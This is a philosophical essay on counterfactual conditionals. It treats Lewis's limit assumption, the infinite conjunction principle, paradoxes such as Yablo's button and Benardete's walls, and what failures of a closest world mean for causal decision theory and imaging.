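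These results are less damaging than the failure of the simple rule. Someone who relies on finitely many of Lewis's counterfactuals will never derive a contradiction from them or have to accept that a slightly longer line would have been a mile long. But the results are still strange, and the usual explanation is that Lewis gave up a principle he should have kept.

### The infinite conjunction principle

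According to the infinite conjunction principle, if A □→ B₁, A □→ B₂, A □→ B₃ and so on are all true, then A □→ (B₁ and B₂ and B₃ and...) is also true. The principle fails for the line if Bₙ is "the line is under 1 + 1/n inches long".

Pollock and Herzberger defended two related principles. One is that, unless A is impossible, the propositions that would be true if A were true are jointly consistent, even if there are infinitely many of them. The other is that if infinitely many propositions would each be true if A were true, and they jointly imply B, then B would also be true if A were true. Lewis reports that both regarded it as decisive that the limit assumption guarantees these principles.

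The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains part of their appeal. On all the main theories, if A □→ B is true and B implies C, then A □→ C is true. The same holds if finitely many propositions would each be true if A were, and together they imply C. For example, if I would have got wet had it rained, and would have got cold had it rained, then I would have got wet and cold had it rained. It is hard to see why the inference should become unreliable when there are infinitely many propositions.

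Fine (2012) drew on Pollock to turn this into an argument in *A difficulty for the possible worlds analysis of counterfactuals*. Fine says we accept the finite rule because whatever follows logically from the things that would be true if A were true would itself be true if A were true. This reason doesn't depend on how many such things there are, so it supports the infinite rule just as well. Bacon finds the argument convincing.

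A defender of Lewis can offer a different reason for the finite rule. If one world shows that B₁ would be true and another shows that B₂ would be true, the closer of the two shows that both would be true. With infinitely many worlds there may be no closest one, just as an infinite set of positive numbers may have no smallest member, so the finite rule could hold without the infinite one. But this argument assumes Lewis's truth condition, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the failure of the infinite rule is evidence against that condition.

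Bacon also argues for the infinite rule from probability. One popular idea is that the probability of "if A, then B" should equal the conditional probability of B given A. Philosophers usually apply it to indicative conditionals, such as "if it rained, they cancelled the match", but similar proposals link counterfactuals to objective chances. Suppose that each of B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on has a probability of 1 given A. The argument then runs:

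1. Given A, the probability that any particular Bₙ is false is 0.
2. By countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability, the probability that at least one of them is false is no greater than 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0.
3. So, given A, the probability that they are all true is 1.
4. By the link between conditionals and conditional probability, "if A, then B₁ and B₂ and B₃ and..." also has a probability of 1.

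Anyone certain of the premises should therefore be certain of the conclusion. The weak point is the link, which leads to well-known impossibility results if applied without restriction. Bacon thinks that philosophers have overstated the significance of these results, and notes that restricted versions of the link are consistent.

Suppose that, if the line is longer than an inch, its excess length is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to half an inch. The probability that it is under 1.1 inches long is then 0.2, and the probability that it is under 1.01 inches is 0.02. Under any other countably additive distribution, the probability that it is under 1 + 1/n inches must also approach zero as n grows, because no excess is smaller than every 1/n. So someone who judges counterfactuals by conditional probability would not accept the implication of Lewis's theory that, for every n, the line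 would have been under 1 + 1/n inches long. On this view, it is a mistake, even before anyone applies the infinite rule, to say that a longer line would have been less than a millionth of an inch longer.

Countable additivity only covers collections whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the example, each exact length has probability zero, so for each length, it is certain that if the line had been longer, it would not have had exactly that length. It is also certain that it would have had some length. This doesn't conflict with the argument, because there are too many lengths to number. Bacon notes that extending the argument to larger collections would take a much less plausible axiom. But a theory based on similarity can't accept the infinite rule for collections that can be numbered and reject it for larger ones, because of how the rule is connected to the ordering of worlds.

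### Why the principle rules out endless descent

An ordering has an endless descent if it contains an infinite sequence of worlds, each closer than the one before. The infinite conjunction principle is valid on an ordering if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whichever propositions we choose for A and the Bs. Bacon shows that, under Lewis's general condition for counterfactuals, the principle is valid on exactly the orderings with no endless descent.

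**If there is an endless descent, the principle fails.** Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the worlds in the descent, each closer than the last. Let A be true only at these worlds, and let Bₙ be true only at xₙ and the worlds after it in the sequence. From any A-world, we can move along the sequence to xₙ, or stay where we are if we have already passed it. Bₙ is true there and at every closer A-world, so A □→ Bₙ is true for every n. But there is no world where all the Bs are true, since Bₙ₊₁ is false at xₙ. So the conclusion of the inference is false.

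**If there is no endless descent, the principle holds.** A path that starts at any A-world and keeps moving to closer ones must stop, and it can only stop at a closest A-world. So for every A-world, some closest A-world is at least as close. This is Kaufmann's condition for the simple rule to agree with the general condition, so we can use the simple rule. If each of the Bs is true at every closest A-world, then so is their infinite conjunction, which would therefore be true if A were.

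The second half works for any number of Bs, including uncountably many. So anyone who uses a similarity ordering and accepts the rule for countable collections is committed to accepting it for all collections.

In the first half, A can be any set of worlds, including sets that no sentence expresses, but the line example shows that the principle can also fail for an ordinary English antecedent.

### Conditional excluded middle fails as well

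Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A □→ B or A □→ not-B is true, because of ties like the one between worlds where Verdi is French and worlds where he is Italian. A limit failure is a counterexample even without ties. Suppose there is only one world for each length of the line, and the draughtswoman again earns $10 if the first non-zero digit of the excess length is odd and nothing if it is even. Among the worlds where she draws a line longer than an inch, for every one where she earns $10 there is a closer one where she earns nothing, and vice versa. So on Lewis's condition, it is false that she would earn $10 if she drew a line longer than an inch, and also false that she would earn nothing, although it is true that she would earn one or the other.

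The same construction works for any endless descent. Let A be true only at the worlds in the descent, and let B be true at every second one. Then neither A □→ B nor A □→ not-B is true. So if conditional excluded middle is valid, the ordering has no endless descent, and the infinite conjunction principle is valid too. Bacon points out that the ordering must be a well-order, which means that no worlds are tied or incomparable and every non-empty set of worlds has a first member. This is surprising, because conditional excluded middle is about a single pair of conditionals and doesn't involve infinity.

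One can keep conditional excluded middle and give up only the infinite rule, but then every failure of the rule produces an ω-inconsistent set of consequences. Suppose that each of the Bs would be true if A were, but it is false that they would all be true if A were. By conditional excluded middle, if A were true, the Bs would not all be true. A's consequences then include each B and the claim that the Bs are not all true. Bacon shows that this combination is logically consistent if one replaces the ordering of worlds with a more abstract device, a filter, but doesn't find it attractive. Eric Swanson has proposed another way to keep conditional excluded middle without closest worlds, though Bacon objects that it brings similar inconsistencies into claims that aren't conditional.

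### Accepting the loss, or giving up similarity

The infinite conjunction principle is plausible, and so is the claim that worlds sometimes get closer and closer without end. But if closeness determines which counterfactuals are true, the principle and the claim can't both be true.

Lewis accepted the loss of the principle rather than impose the limit assumption. The loss may seem less strange if we compare his counterfactuals to the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which eventually fall below any given positive number, though none of them is below every positive number. "If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been under 1.01 inches long" could similarly mean that the line is under 1.01 inches long in every close enough world where it is longer than an inch, with how close is enough depending on the length chosen as the limit. This reading is not paradoxical, but it is doubtful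 that people mean this, because someone who asks what would have happened seems to be asking about a single course of events, in which everything that would have happened does happen.

Bacon instead attributes the conflict to similarity. The principle would not conflict with endless sequences of ever closer worlds if closeness didn't decide which counterfactuals are true. Bacon's main concern is two paradoxes, one about an endless series of choices and the other about an endless series of walls. Hájek also wants to replace similarity, but for different reasons.

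Bacon has an argument against similarity theories that doesn't involve infinity. Two balls, A and B, are balanced at opposite ends of a half-pipe. If either toppled, it would roll across and knock the other over. A buzzer sounds if A leaves its place while B is still in position, but not if B leaves while A is still in position. So it seems the buzzer would sound if A toppled, but not if B toppled. This is impossible on any similarity theory. The closest worlds where A topples are worlds where B topples, and the closest worlds where B topples are worlds where A topples, so they must be the same worlds, and the buzzer can't sound in one case and not in the other.

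This is a strong example, but similarity theorists can reply that we may be hearing "if A toppled" as "if A toppled first". It isn't true that A would topple first if B toppled, so on this reading it is no longer the case that each antecedent would hold if the other did, and the argument fails. Bacon acknowledges that a similarity theorist can appeal to such shifts in context.

On the version of Bacon's own theory that keeps conditional excluded middle, there is a particular length the line would have had, but which length depends on chance or is indeterminate. The infinite conjunction principle then holds, without implying that the line would have been within a millionth of an inch of its actual length. But Bacon has to reject the inference from "if A, it would be that C" and "if B, it would be that C" to "if A or B, it would be that C". In Bacon's example, John and Mary are former partners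 who now dislike each other, and neither plans to go to a party. Either would make it a success by coming alone. But if John or Mary had come, they might both have come, and then the party would have been a disaster. A similarity theorist can answer that worlds where both come are less similar to the actual world than worlds where only one does, so the party would still have been a success.

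## Paradoxes of infinitely many choices or obstacles

Bacon gives up the inference in the John and Mary example mainly because of two paradoxes. Each involves infinitely many plausible counterfactuals, one for each day or place, that together lead to a contradiction. One is a decision problem in which the logic of counterfactuals conflicts with a modest assumption about what a rational agent would do.

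### Yablo's Button

Suppose that time has no beginning, so that every day has a day before it. On each day a man chooses whether to press a button. The first press gives him a chocolate, which he enjoys at once, and any later press gives him a painful shock. If he has been pressing for ever, so that there was no first press, every press gives a shock. A display reads "Chocolate" if he has never pressed before and "Zap" if he has. Two rules seem to describe what a rational man would do:

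1. If the display reads "Chocolate", press the button.
2. If the display reads "Zap", leave it alone.

Nobody could follow both rules every day. Suppose the man does. If he never presses the button, the display always reads "Chocolate", and he breaks rule 1 every day. So he must press it on some day. By rule 2, this is his first press. But then the display also read "Chocolate" the day before, when he didn't press the button, and that breaks rule 1.

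The button is named after a paradox by Stephen Yablo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* describes an infinite list in which every entry reads "All of the subsequent sentences are false", so the entries can't consistently be called true or false. In *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*, Schmid and Malpass credit Nicholas Shackel with finding the common form of many such puzzles. If a series has no first member, it can't be true of every member that something happens there if and only if it has happened at no earlier member. To follow both rules, the man would have to press the button on exactly those days with no earlier press, which is logically impossible.

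He can follow either rule alone. If he presses every day, he never breaks rule 1, because the display never reads "Chocolate", but he gets only shocks. If he presses on just one day, he never breaks rule 2 and gets a chocolate without any shocks, but he breaks rule 1 on every earlier day. Whatever he does, he breaks one of the rules on infinitely many days.

Now consider Ann, who likes chocolate, dislikes shocks and will never see such a button. It would be harsh to call her irrational because she could not follow both rules for ever. We can still ask what she would do on any one day, and two counterfactuals seem true of each:

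- If Ann faced the button every day and had not pressed it before this day, she would press it on this day.
- If Ann faced the button every day and had pressed it before this day, she would leave it alone on this day.

Bacon once argued that these are all true together, using a similarity ordering that violates the limit assumption. Among worlds where Ann faces the button, world A is at least as close as world B if, on every day she breaks a rule in A, she also breaks one in B.

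Suppose that Ann had never pressed before yesterday. Then she must have lapsed on every earlier day. The closest world is the one where she pressed yesterday and has not pressed since, because she has no further lapses there. In that world, she takes the chocolate. Suppose instead that she had pressed at some time before yesterday. Any world where she also pressed yesterday is further away than an otherwise identical world where she left the button alone that day. So by Lewis's general condition, she would have left it alone yesterday.

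There is no closest world where Ann faces the button. If her first press was five days ago, a world where it was six days ago is closer, because that removes a lapse. If she has been pressing for ever, removing any one press gives a closer world. Not all these worlds are comparable, which Lewis would not accept, so Bacon also gives a version that fits Lewis's theory. It ranks worlds by the length of the run without lapses, counting back from a fixed day such as today. That run can be as long as one likes but not infinite, so there is still no closest world.

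### A contradiction from five rules

Fine's 2012 paper contains a result that threatens this account of Ann. The derivation below follows Bacon's shorter version, which uses five rules:

- **Identity:** A □→ A.
- **Substitution:** if A and A′ are logically equivalent, then A □→ B implies A′ □→ B.
- **Weakening:** if B implies C, then A □→ B implies A □→ C.
- **Disjunction:** A □→ C and B □→ C together imply (A or B) □→ C.
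- **Infinite conjunction:** if each of infinitely many things would be so if A were, then they would all be so together.

Let Uₙ mean that Ann faces the button and that, up to and including the day n days ago, she had never pressed it. U₁ implies U₂, because if Ann had not pressed the button by the end of yesterday, she had not pressed it by the end of the day before. Similarly, U₂ implies U₃, and so on. Let V be the infinite disjunction "U₁ or U₂ or U₃ or...", which is true exactly when Ann faces the button and, by the end of some past day, had never pressed it.

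1. U₂ □→ not-U₁. If Ann had not pressed by the end of the day before yesterday, she would have pressed yesterday.
2. (U₁ or U₂) □→ not-U₁. This follows by substitution, since U₁ implies U₂, which makes "U₁ or U₂" equivalent to U₂.
3. (V and not-U₁) □→ not-U₁. This follows from identity and weakening.
4. ((U₁ or U₂) or (V and not-U₁)) □→ not-U₁. This follows from steps 2 and 3 by disjunction.
5. V □→ not-U₁. This follows by substitution, because the long antecedent in step 4 is equivalent to V.
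6. V □→ not-Uₙ, for every n. The same reasoning works for every earlier day.
7. V □→ (not-U₁ and not-U₂ and not-U₃ and...). This follows by infinite conjunction.

If every Uₙ is false, V is false. So if there had been a time before Ann had ever pressed the button, there would have been no such time. On the usual definition, this makes V impossible, but V seems possible, since it requires only that someone face the button and not press it before some day.

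The derivation doesn't use Ann's dislike of shocks. A man who presses every day obeys rule 1 every day, but by Fine's result it still can't be true of every day that he would have taken the chocolate that day if he had not pressed before.

### Walls and falling balls

José Benardete published the other paradox in 1964. In a slightly tidied version, a man sets out to walk a mile from A to B. One god will put up a wall at the half-mile mark if he gets past the quarter-mile mark. Another will put one up at the quarter-mile mark if he gets past the eighth-mile mark, and so on without end. The man can't move beyond A, since any distance, however short, would take him past points where a wall should have stopped him. Yet no god builds a wall, because he never gets far enough to prompt one. Benardete accepted this result and wrote that the man would report "a strange field of force".

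Let Pₙ mean that the man has passed the mark 1/2ⁿ of a mile from A. For every n, Pₙ implies Pₙ₊₁, and the gods' intentions give us Pₙ₊₁ □→ not-Pₙ. The same derivation, with Pₙ in place of Uₙ, shows that if the man had got any distance past A, he would not have got any distance past A. The derivation doesn't depend on his trying to walk, so the contradiction arises even if he never sets out, and positing an invisible force that holds him at A doesn't remove it.

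Fine's own example is an infinite row of balls balanced on a slope, each positioned so that if it toppled, it would knock over the next one down. It seems that if the second ball toppled, the first would still be standing. In general, if ball n + 1 toppled, ball n would not have toppled, which again has the form of step 1. But one ball's toppling causes the next to topple without logically implying it, so Fine needs one more rule, restricted transitivity: if A □→ B and (A and B) □→ C, then A □→ C.

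### Giving up infinite conjunction

Lewis's theory blocks the derivation at step 7. This preserves all of Ann's daily counterfactuals, all of the gods' intentions, the possibility of walking, and every rule about finitely many propositions.

But Lewis's theory allows every step before that. On his theory, if there had been a time before Ann had pressed, she would have pressed by yesterday, by the day before yesterday, and so on for every earlier day. Bacon points out that each of these conditionals sounds wrong even on its own. Supposing that Ann had once not pressed doesn't seem to imply that she had pressed by last Tuesday, or by any other particular date. Bacon concludes that the mistake comes before the infinite rule is applied.

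A follower of Lewis can explain these results by counting worlds as closer the more rational Ann is in them, within the limits of the supposition. A world where she first presses earlier is then always closer, because fewer lapses come before the press. Anyone who wants her daily counterfactuals to be true has to give her rationality some weight of this kind. The explanation is fair, but it offers no independent reason to believe that she would have pressed by last Tuesday.

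Someone who drops infinite conjunction but keeps conditional excluded middle is in a worse position. On this view, it is either true that Ann's first press would have been an odd number of days ago or true that it would have been an even number of days ago, yet for each particular number, it is false that her first press would have been that many days ago.

Caie raises a further objection in *Benardete's Paradox and the Logic of Counterfactuals*. Suppose Joshua and Aparna are playing a quiz game, and take three claims: if Joshua were to answer, he would get it right; if Aparna were to answer, she would get it right; and if either were to answer, at least one would get it wrong. These sound contradictory, and they are on both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, given that each player could answer. The claims about the gods are similar, except that there are infinitely many gods. Each god would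 stop the man if he got far enough, yet if he got any distance at all, some god would have failed. Caie shows that these claims are contradictory on Lewis's theory with the limit assumption but consistent without it. Caie counts this in favour of the assumption, which gives a principled reason to say that the gods could not all have had the power to carry out their intentions.

### Giving up substitution

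Fine rejects the move from step 1 to step 2. If Ann had not pressed by the end of the day before yesterday, she would have pressed yesterday. But if she had either not pressed by the end of the day before yesterday or not pressed by the end of yesterday, it is less clear that she would have pressed yesterday, because in one of the two cases she didn't. The two antecedents are logically equivalent, but only the second states this case explicitly.

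Fine's truth-maker semantics builds in this difference. It replaces whole worlds with states, which are parts of worlds. A state exactly verifies a sentence if it makes the sentence true and contains nothing irrelevant to it. The state of its snowing exactly verifies "it is snowing", but the larger state of its snowing while someone sits indoors does not. A state exactly verifies a disjunction if it exactly verifies either disjunct or combines an exact verifier of one with an exact verifier of the other. A □→ B is true if, for every state that exactly verifies A, every possible outcome of imposing that state on the world makes B true.

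The effect is clearest in an example from *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, a critical discussion of Fine's theory. Suppose that if Sue took her pills, she would get better. It doesn't follow that she would get better if she either took her pills and cyanide or took her pills and no cyanide. This second antecedent is logically equivalent to "Sue took her pills", but one of its exact verifiers is a state where she takes cyanide.

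Fine can therefore keep infinite conjunction, and later versions of the theory also keep the disjunction rule without restriction. Some linguistic evidence also favors theories like his. In *Counterfactuals, hyperintensionality and Hurford disjunctions*, Güngör tested four theories on a story about two children on a seesaw and found that Fine's did better, along with another theory that draws more distinctions between equivalent sentences.

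The same feature creates a problem with much simpler sentences. Suppose someone would have gone skiing if it had snowed yesterday. One way for it to snow is for a hundred feet to fall, and then they would not have gone. Fine's condition covers every way for the antecedent to be true, so it makes the counterfactual false. The natural repair is to consider only the ways most similar to what actually happened, but that brings back the question of what to do when there is no closest world. *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?* examines two answers. The first is Lewis's condition, which makes infinite conjunction fail. The second requires B to hold in *all* the A-worlds when none is closest, which makes disjunction fail. If we have to give up one of those rules anyway, there is little reason to give up substitution as well.

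Bacon adds a result about theories that treat "if A or B, then C" as equivalent to "if A, then C, and if B, then C". If such a theory also lets us reorder, regroup, distribute and repeat the parts of an antecedent, it must allow a terrible inference: if I would have a pleasant time drinking this hot drink, and a pleasant time riding this roller coaster, I would have a pleasant time doing both at once. Fine's later theory blocks this inference because it does not always let us swap "A" and "A and A" in an antecedent. That restriction is hard to believe, and unlike in the cyanide case, no persuasive examples support it.

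Giving up substitution also causes a problem for decision theory. If an act's value depends on what would happen if the agent performed it, two logically equivalent descriptions of an act could give it different values, even for an agent who knows they are equivalent. Bacon prefers to keep the logic unchanged and say that mentioning cyanide or a shark attack changes what the listener takes into account.

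Bacon complains that the idea of imposing a change on a world, which Fine's approach uses, is never properly explained. Brast-McKie's *Counterfactual Worlds* (2025) extends the approach to tensed counterfactuals without taking either imposition or similarity as basic. It defines worlds in terms of states, times and the possible transitions between states.

### Giving up disjunction

Bacon keeps both infinite conjunction and substitution, and rejects step 4. On this view, each antecedent has a selected world, but the selection is random and closeness does not determine it. The worlds selected for A, for B and for "A or B" may all be different, so something can be true at the first two and false at the third.

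Suppose the world selected for V is one where Ann first pressed five days ago. Let C mean that she had pressed by the end of the day ten days ago.

- If she had not pressed by the end of the day eleven days ago, she would have pressed the next day, so C would be true.
- If there had been a time before she ever pressed, but she had pressed by the end of the day eleven days ago, C would certainly be true.
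- These two antecedents together cover every way for V to be true. But at the world selected for V, Ann first pressed five days ago, so C is false there.

So the disjunction rule fails, but we can't know that this instance is the one that fails, because which day the selection gives is a matter of chance or indeterminate. Bacon counts this as an advantage, since it explains why no particular instance of the rule looks false. The view also has a version without conditional excluded middle. On that version, for any given day, it is false that Ann would have pressed by then and also false that she would not have.

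For any given day, Ann would have taken the chocolate if she had not pressed before. Yet the strangest consequence is that if there had been a time before which she had not pressed, then for all we know she would never have pressed at all. Bacon similarly holds that if infinitely many gods had failed to build their walls, we could not say what would have happened, and perhaps every god would have failed.

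One might object that we can't say what Ann would do in either case, since even the supposition that she had not pressed before yesterday involves infinitely many lapses. Bacon's model contains an answer. Informally, if a supposition determines which act would be best on some day, and is compatible with that act, then the selected world includes it. The supposition that Ann had not pressed before yesterday implies that yesterday's display read "Chocolate", which makes pressing best. V doesn't determine what the display read on any particular day, so it doesn't determine which act would be best.

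Giving up disjunction means giving up other rules too. Bacon proves that adding either disjunction or restricted transitivity to the proposed logic yields all of Stalnaker's logic. The same is true of the rule that if A □→ B and B □→ A, then A and B have the same consequences. Anyone persuaded by the example of the two balls on the half-pipe already had reason to doubt that last rule, but everyone else has to give up several attractive rules at once.

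The link between counterfactuals and conditional chances is the other support for the logic, but it can't be used to support Ann's counterfactuals. Suppose V has a positive chance. Then, by countable additivity, some Uₘ also has a positive chance. Since Uₘ implies Uₘ₊₁, Uₘ has a positive chance given Uₘ₊₁, and so does Ann's having turned down a chocolate m days ago. If she were certain to take the chocolate on every such day, V would therefore have zero chance, and the link doesn't apply to antecedents with zero chance. The logic allows Ann's counterfactuals to be true together, but they need some other support.

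### What would a rational agent do on each day?

The remaining option is to keep all five rules and deny that Ann's daily counterfactuals are all true. Caie gives this answer for the gods. For Ann, it means that on some day she would have turned down the chocolate even though the display offered it. Bacon thinks this would undermine the possibility of a rational being, and finds the answer just as puzzling for the gods. Each god could have the required disposition alone, and their intentions seem independent, so it is unclear why they could not all have it together.

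*Grim Reaper Paradoxes and Patchwork Principles* (2024) makes this less puzzling with an example about light bulbs that can be joined end to end. Each bulb is disposed to be on if and only if no bulb to its left is on. In a row of four, the leftmost is on and the others are off. But if sixteen are joined in a ring, each bulb is to the left of itself, so each would have to be on if and only if it was off. Every bulb is possible alone, and nothing here is infinite, but they can't all act on their dispositions in that arrangement. The comparison isn't perfect, because the bulbs are supposed to act on their dispositions, whereas the gods never need to. Still, it shows that one can't infer that dispositions are compatible from the fact that each is possible.

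The antecedents in Ann's case also matter, because they concern her own conduct as well as her circumstances. If the display read "Chocolate" on some day, Ann would already have turned down a free chocolate on each of infinitely many earlier days. Bacon grants that a rational person need not act rationally under every supposition, such as the supposition that she has been hit hard on the head, but doubts that the button is like that. The two cases are at least somewhat alike, since we can be confident that Ann would take a free chocolate from an ordinary button tomorrow without knowing what she would do after infinitely many refusals.

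It is also doubtful that rule 1 is always rational. However the man behaves, he gets at most one chocolate. If he cares only about the total, pressing on just one day is as good as anything he could do, though it breaks rule 1 infinitely often. He loses nothing by turning down the chocolate today if he takes it tomorrow. Rule 1 needs a further assumption, such as that he always prefers to have the chocolate sooner, or that he cares only about the current day.

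A more drastic response is to deny that anyone could face the button. Causal finitists hold that nothing can have infinitely many causes, which would rule out the button's endless record of earlier days. Schmid and Malpass argue that this is a major commitment, because the view plausibly implies that the past is finite and that time comes in smallest steps. It also wouldn't help with Ann's case. On Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, if the antecedents of the counterfactuals about her were impossible, it would be trivially true both that she would take the chocolate and that she would refuse it.

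## How expected utility depends on a closest world

The counterfactuals about Ann describe what she would do. Causal decision theory needs counterfactuals about what an agent's acts would lead to, and it needs probabilities for them. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Stalnaker proposed a way of using them. Take a set of states, exactly one of which must obtain. For each state S, multiply the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A by the utility of doing A in S, then add up the results:

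u(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the money would be in the opaque box is the same whichever act the agent performs. The formula therefore gives taking both boxes an expected utility $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, as causal decision theorists say it should.

Gibbard and Harper developed and published this proposal. They called Stalnaker's sum the "utility" of an act and contrasted it with the act's "value", which uses the conditional probability P(S | A) in place of P(A □→ S). Evidential decision theory maximizes value, and causal decision theory maximizes utility. They assumed that for each act there is a unique world that would result from it, and acknowledged that dropping this assumption requires a more general approach. In *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, Cantwell (2012) calls the assumption implausible and says that the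 account "breaks down" without it.

Expected utility is an average, so its weights must add up to one. James Joyce, who wrote a 1999 book on the foundations of causal decision theory, pointed out that the weights in Stalnaker's formula are guaranteed to do so only if conditional excluded middle holds. Suppose the states are S and not-S. If A is possible, A □→ S and A □→ not-S can't both be true on Lewis's condition, so their probabilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. If the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to neither being true, the weights add up to only 0.7.

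Ties are enough to cause this problem. In an example from Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, someone offers to sell you a $1 bet on a coin toss for $100. If you took it, you would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land, so it is false that you would lose $99 if you took the bet, and also false that you would lose $100. Both weights are then zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero and the formula permits you to take it.

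Stalnaker's treatment of ties doesn't fully solve this, because it allows "you would lose $99 or you would lose $100" to be true without either half being determinately true. Gallow points out that the formula requires that, for each act, it is true of some particular outcome that the act would lead to it. Cantwell is more optimistic, because one can be fairly confident that a coin heavily biased towards heads will land heads if flipped, even though this isn't determinately true before the flip. If that confidence can serve as a weight, the weights may add up to one after all.

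This reply is plausible for coins, where at least two worlds are good candidates for the one that would result. In a limit failure there are no candidates, because for every world where the antecedent is true, there is a closer one where it is also true.

### Two outcomes that alternate without end

Suppose that the draughtswoman's job now pays $10 if the first non-zero digit of the excess length is odd and $2 if it is even, and that dollars measure utility. She is certain that she will turn the job down and draw a line exactly an inch long. Let A be "she draws a line longer than an inch" and S be "the digit is odd". As before, the two payments alternate without end among ever closer A-worlds, so Lewis's condition makes A □→ S and A □→ not-S both false. Stalnaker's formula gives:

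u(A) = 0 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 0

So a job that can't pay less than $2 has an expected utility of zero. The other rules for counterfactuals also fail. The simple rule makes both counterfactuals true, so the job appears to be worth more than it could pay.

| Rule | Weight on $10 | Weight on $2 | Expected utility of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 1 | 1 | 12 |
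| Stalnaker's selection function | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Lewis's condition avoids contradictions here, but it leads to bad choices. If someone offered the draughtswoman $1 to turn down the job, then according to the formula she should accept, even though the job pays at least $2 in every world where she does it.

The recommendation also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding the same number to every utility should make no difference to what an agent ought to do, just as switching from Celsius to kelvins makes no difference to which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose that turning the job down would cost the draughtswoman a $5 cancellation fee. The job has an expected utility of 0 and declining has −5, so the formula tells her to take the job. Now add 100 to every utility:

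- Taking the job: 0 × 110 + 0 × 102 = 0.
- Declining: 1 × 95 = 95.

The formula now ranks declining above taking the job, though only the numbers representing her preferences have changed. In general, if an option's weights add up to w, adding 100 to every utility raises its expected utility by 100w. This doesn't affect the ranking when w is the same for every option. But w is zero for the job and one for declining, so adding a large enough number to every utility can reverse the ranking.

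An agent can face a milder form of this problem without being certain of a limit failure. Suppose the draughtswoman gives probability 0.9 to lengths coming in tiny steps and 0.1 to there being no smallest step. She is sure that if there are steps, the smallest one above an inch would earn her $10. The weights are then 0.9 on $10 and 0 on $2, which makes the job worth $9. The natural correction, dividing by the sum of the weights, gives $10 but ignores the possibility that there is no smallest step, in which case she might earn only $2. This correction is also impossible when the weights sum to zero.

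### How finely to divide the outcomes

Cantwell objects that a decision theory based on Lewis's conditionals would be "intolerably sensitive" to how one divides up the outcomes. On Lewis's account, it can be true that one outcome or the other would result even when neither separate counterfactual is true, as with Bizet and Verdi. The probability that one or the other would result is then greater than the sum of the probabilities of the two separate counterfactuals.

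Suppose the job pays $10 whether the digit is odd or even. If we divide the outcomes by pay, there is only one, and the job is worth $10. If we divide them by whether the digit is odd, there are two, each with a weight of zero, and the job is worth nothing. Separating only outcomes that differ in utility would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the job paid $10 or $2 depending on the digit.

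Expected utility can be estimated without a closest world when the payments approach a single sum. Suppose a draughtswoman earns $10 for drawing a line longer than an inch, less $1 for every tenth of an inch over, and her possible earnings are divided into ten-cent bands. On Lewis's condition, if she drew such a line, she would earn at least $9.90 but less than $10, because the worlds where the excess is a hundredth of an inch or less are closer than all the other worlds where the line is longer than an inch. The top band therefore has a weight of one, and the job is worth between $9.90 and $10. With one-cent bands, it is worth between $9.99 and $10.

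If each exact sum is instead a separate outcome, every weight is zero, because for any sum below $10 there are closer worlds where she earns more. The job is then worth nothing. The same is true for an infinite series of bands: below $9, from $9 to $9.90, from $9.90 to $9.99, and so on. The finite divisions give values that approach $10, but the infinite ones give zero. The infinite conjunction principle fails here, because it is certain for each band that her earnings would not fall in it, yet also certain that they would fall in one of the bands.

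### Moving probability to the closest world

Some causal decision theorists use a method called imaging instead of the probabilities of counterfactuals. To suppose that A is true, they move the probability of each world to the closest A-world. A world where A is already true keeps its probability, because it is its own closest A-world.

Newcomb's problem shows how this differs from conditioning, which sets the probability of every world where A is false to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time in either case. In the closest world where she takes one box, the opaque box contains the same amount, since her choice doesn't affect it.

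| World | Probability now | Imaged on taking one box | Conditioned on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, with $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Both boxes, with $1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, opaque one empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging leaves the probability of the money at 0.5, while conditioning raises it to 0.99. Lewis proved in 1976 that if there is always a unique closest A-world, the probability of S after imaging on A equals the probability of A □→ S. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, notes that conditional excluded middle guarantees a unique closest world.

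*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes evidential decision theory and the main versions of causal decision theory as members of one family. Each theory calculates the value of an act by revising the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it, then averaging the values of the possible worlds, weighted by the revised probabilities. The theories differ in how they revise the probabilities, but the result must always be a probability function that gives the act a probability of one.

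Suppose a draughtswoman assigns all her probability to worlds where a line is exactly an inch long, and let A be the proposition that the line is longer than that. Imaging on A should move the probability of each world to the closest world where A is true, but there is no closest one. If the probability isn't reassigned to any world, the total after imaging is zero instead of one. If it moves to a world with a 1.01-inch line, that world isn't the closest, because one with a 1.001-inch line is closer.

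Spreading the probability over several worlds works well for ties. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, half of it could go to worlds where both are French and half to worlds where both are Italian. But any way of spreading it over an endless sequence of worlds with lines of 1.1 inches, 1.01 inches, 1.001 inches and so on favours worlds that are less like the actual one. The shares have to add up to one, so some finite number of worlds at the start of the sequence must receive at least 99 per cent of the probability. The infinitely many worlds after them are all closer to the actual world, but together they receive at most 1 per cent.

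One could avoid this by giving up countable additivity. Each world in the sequence could then have a probability of zero, while the worlds beyond any given point have a total probability of one. This respects closeness. But if the draughtswoman earns $10 in every second world of the sequence, closeness allows the probability that she earns $10 to be anything from zero to one, because worlds where she earns $10 and worlds where she doesn't both occur beyond every point.

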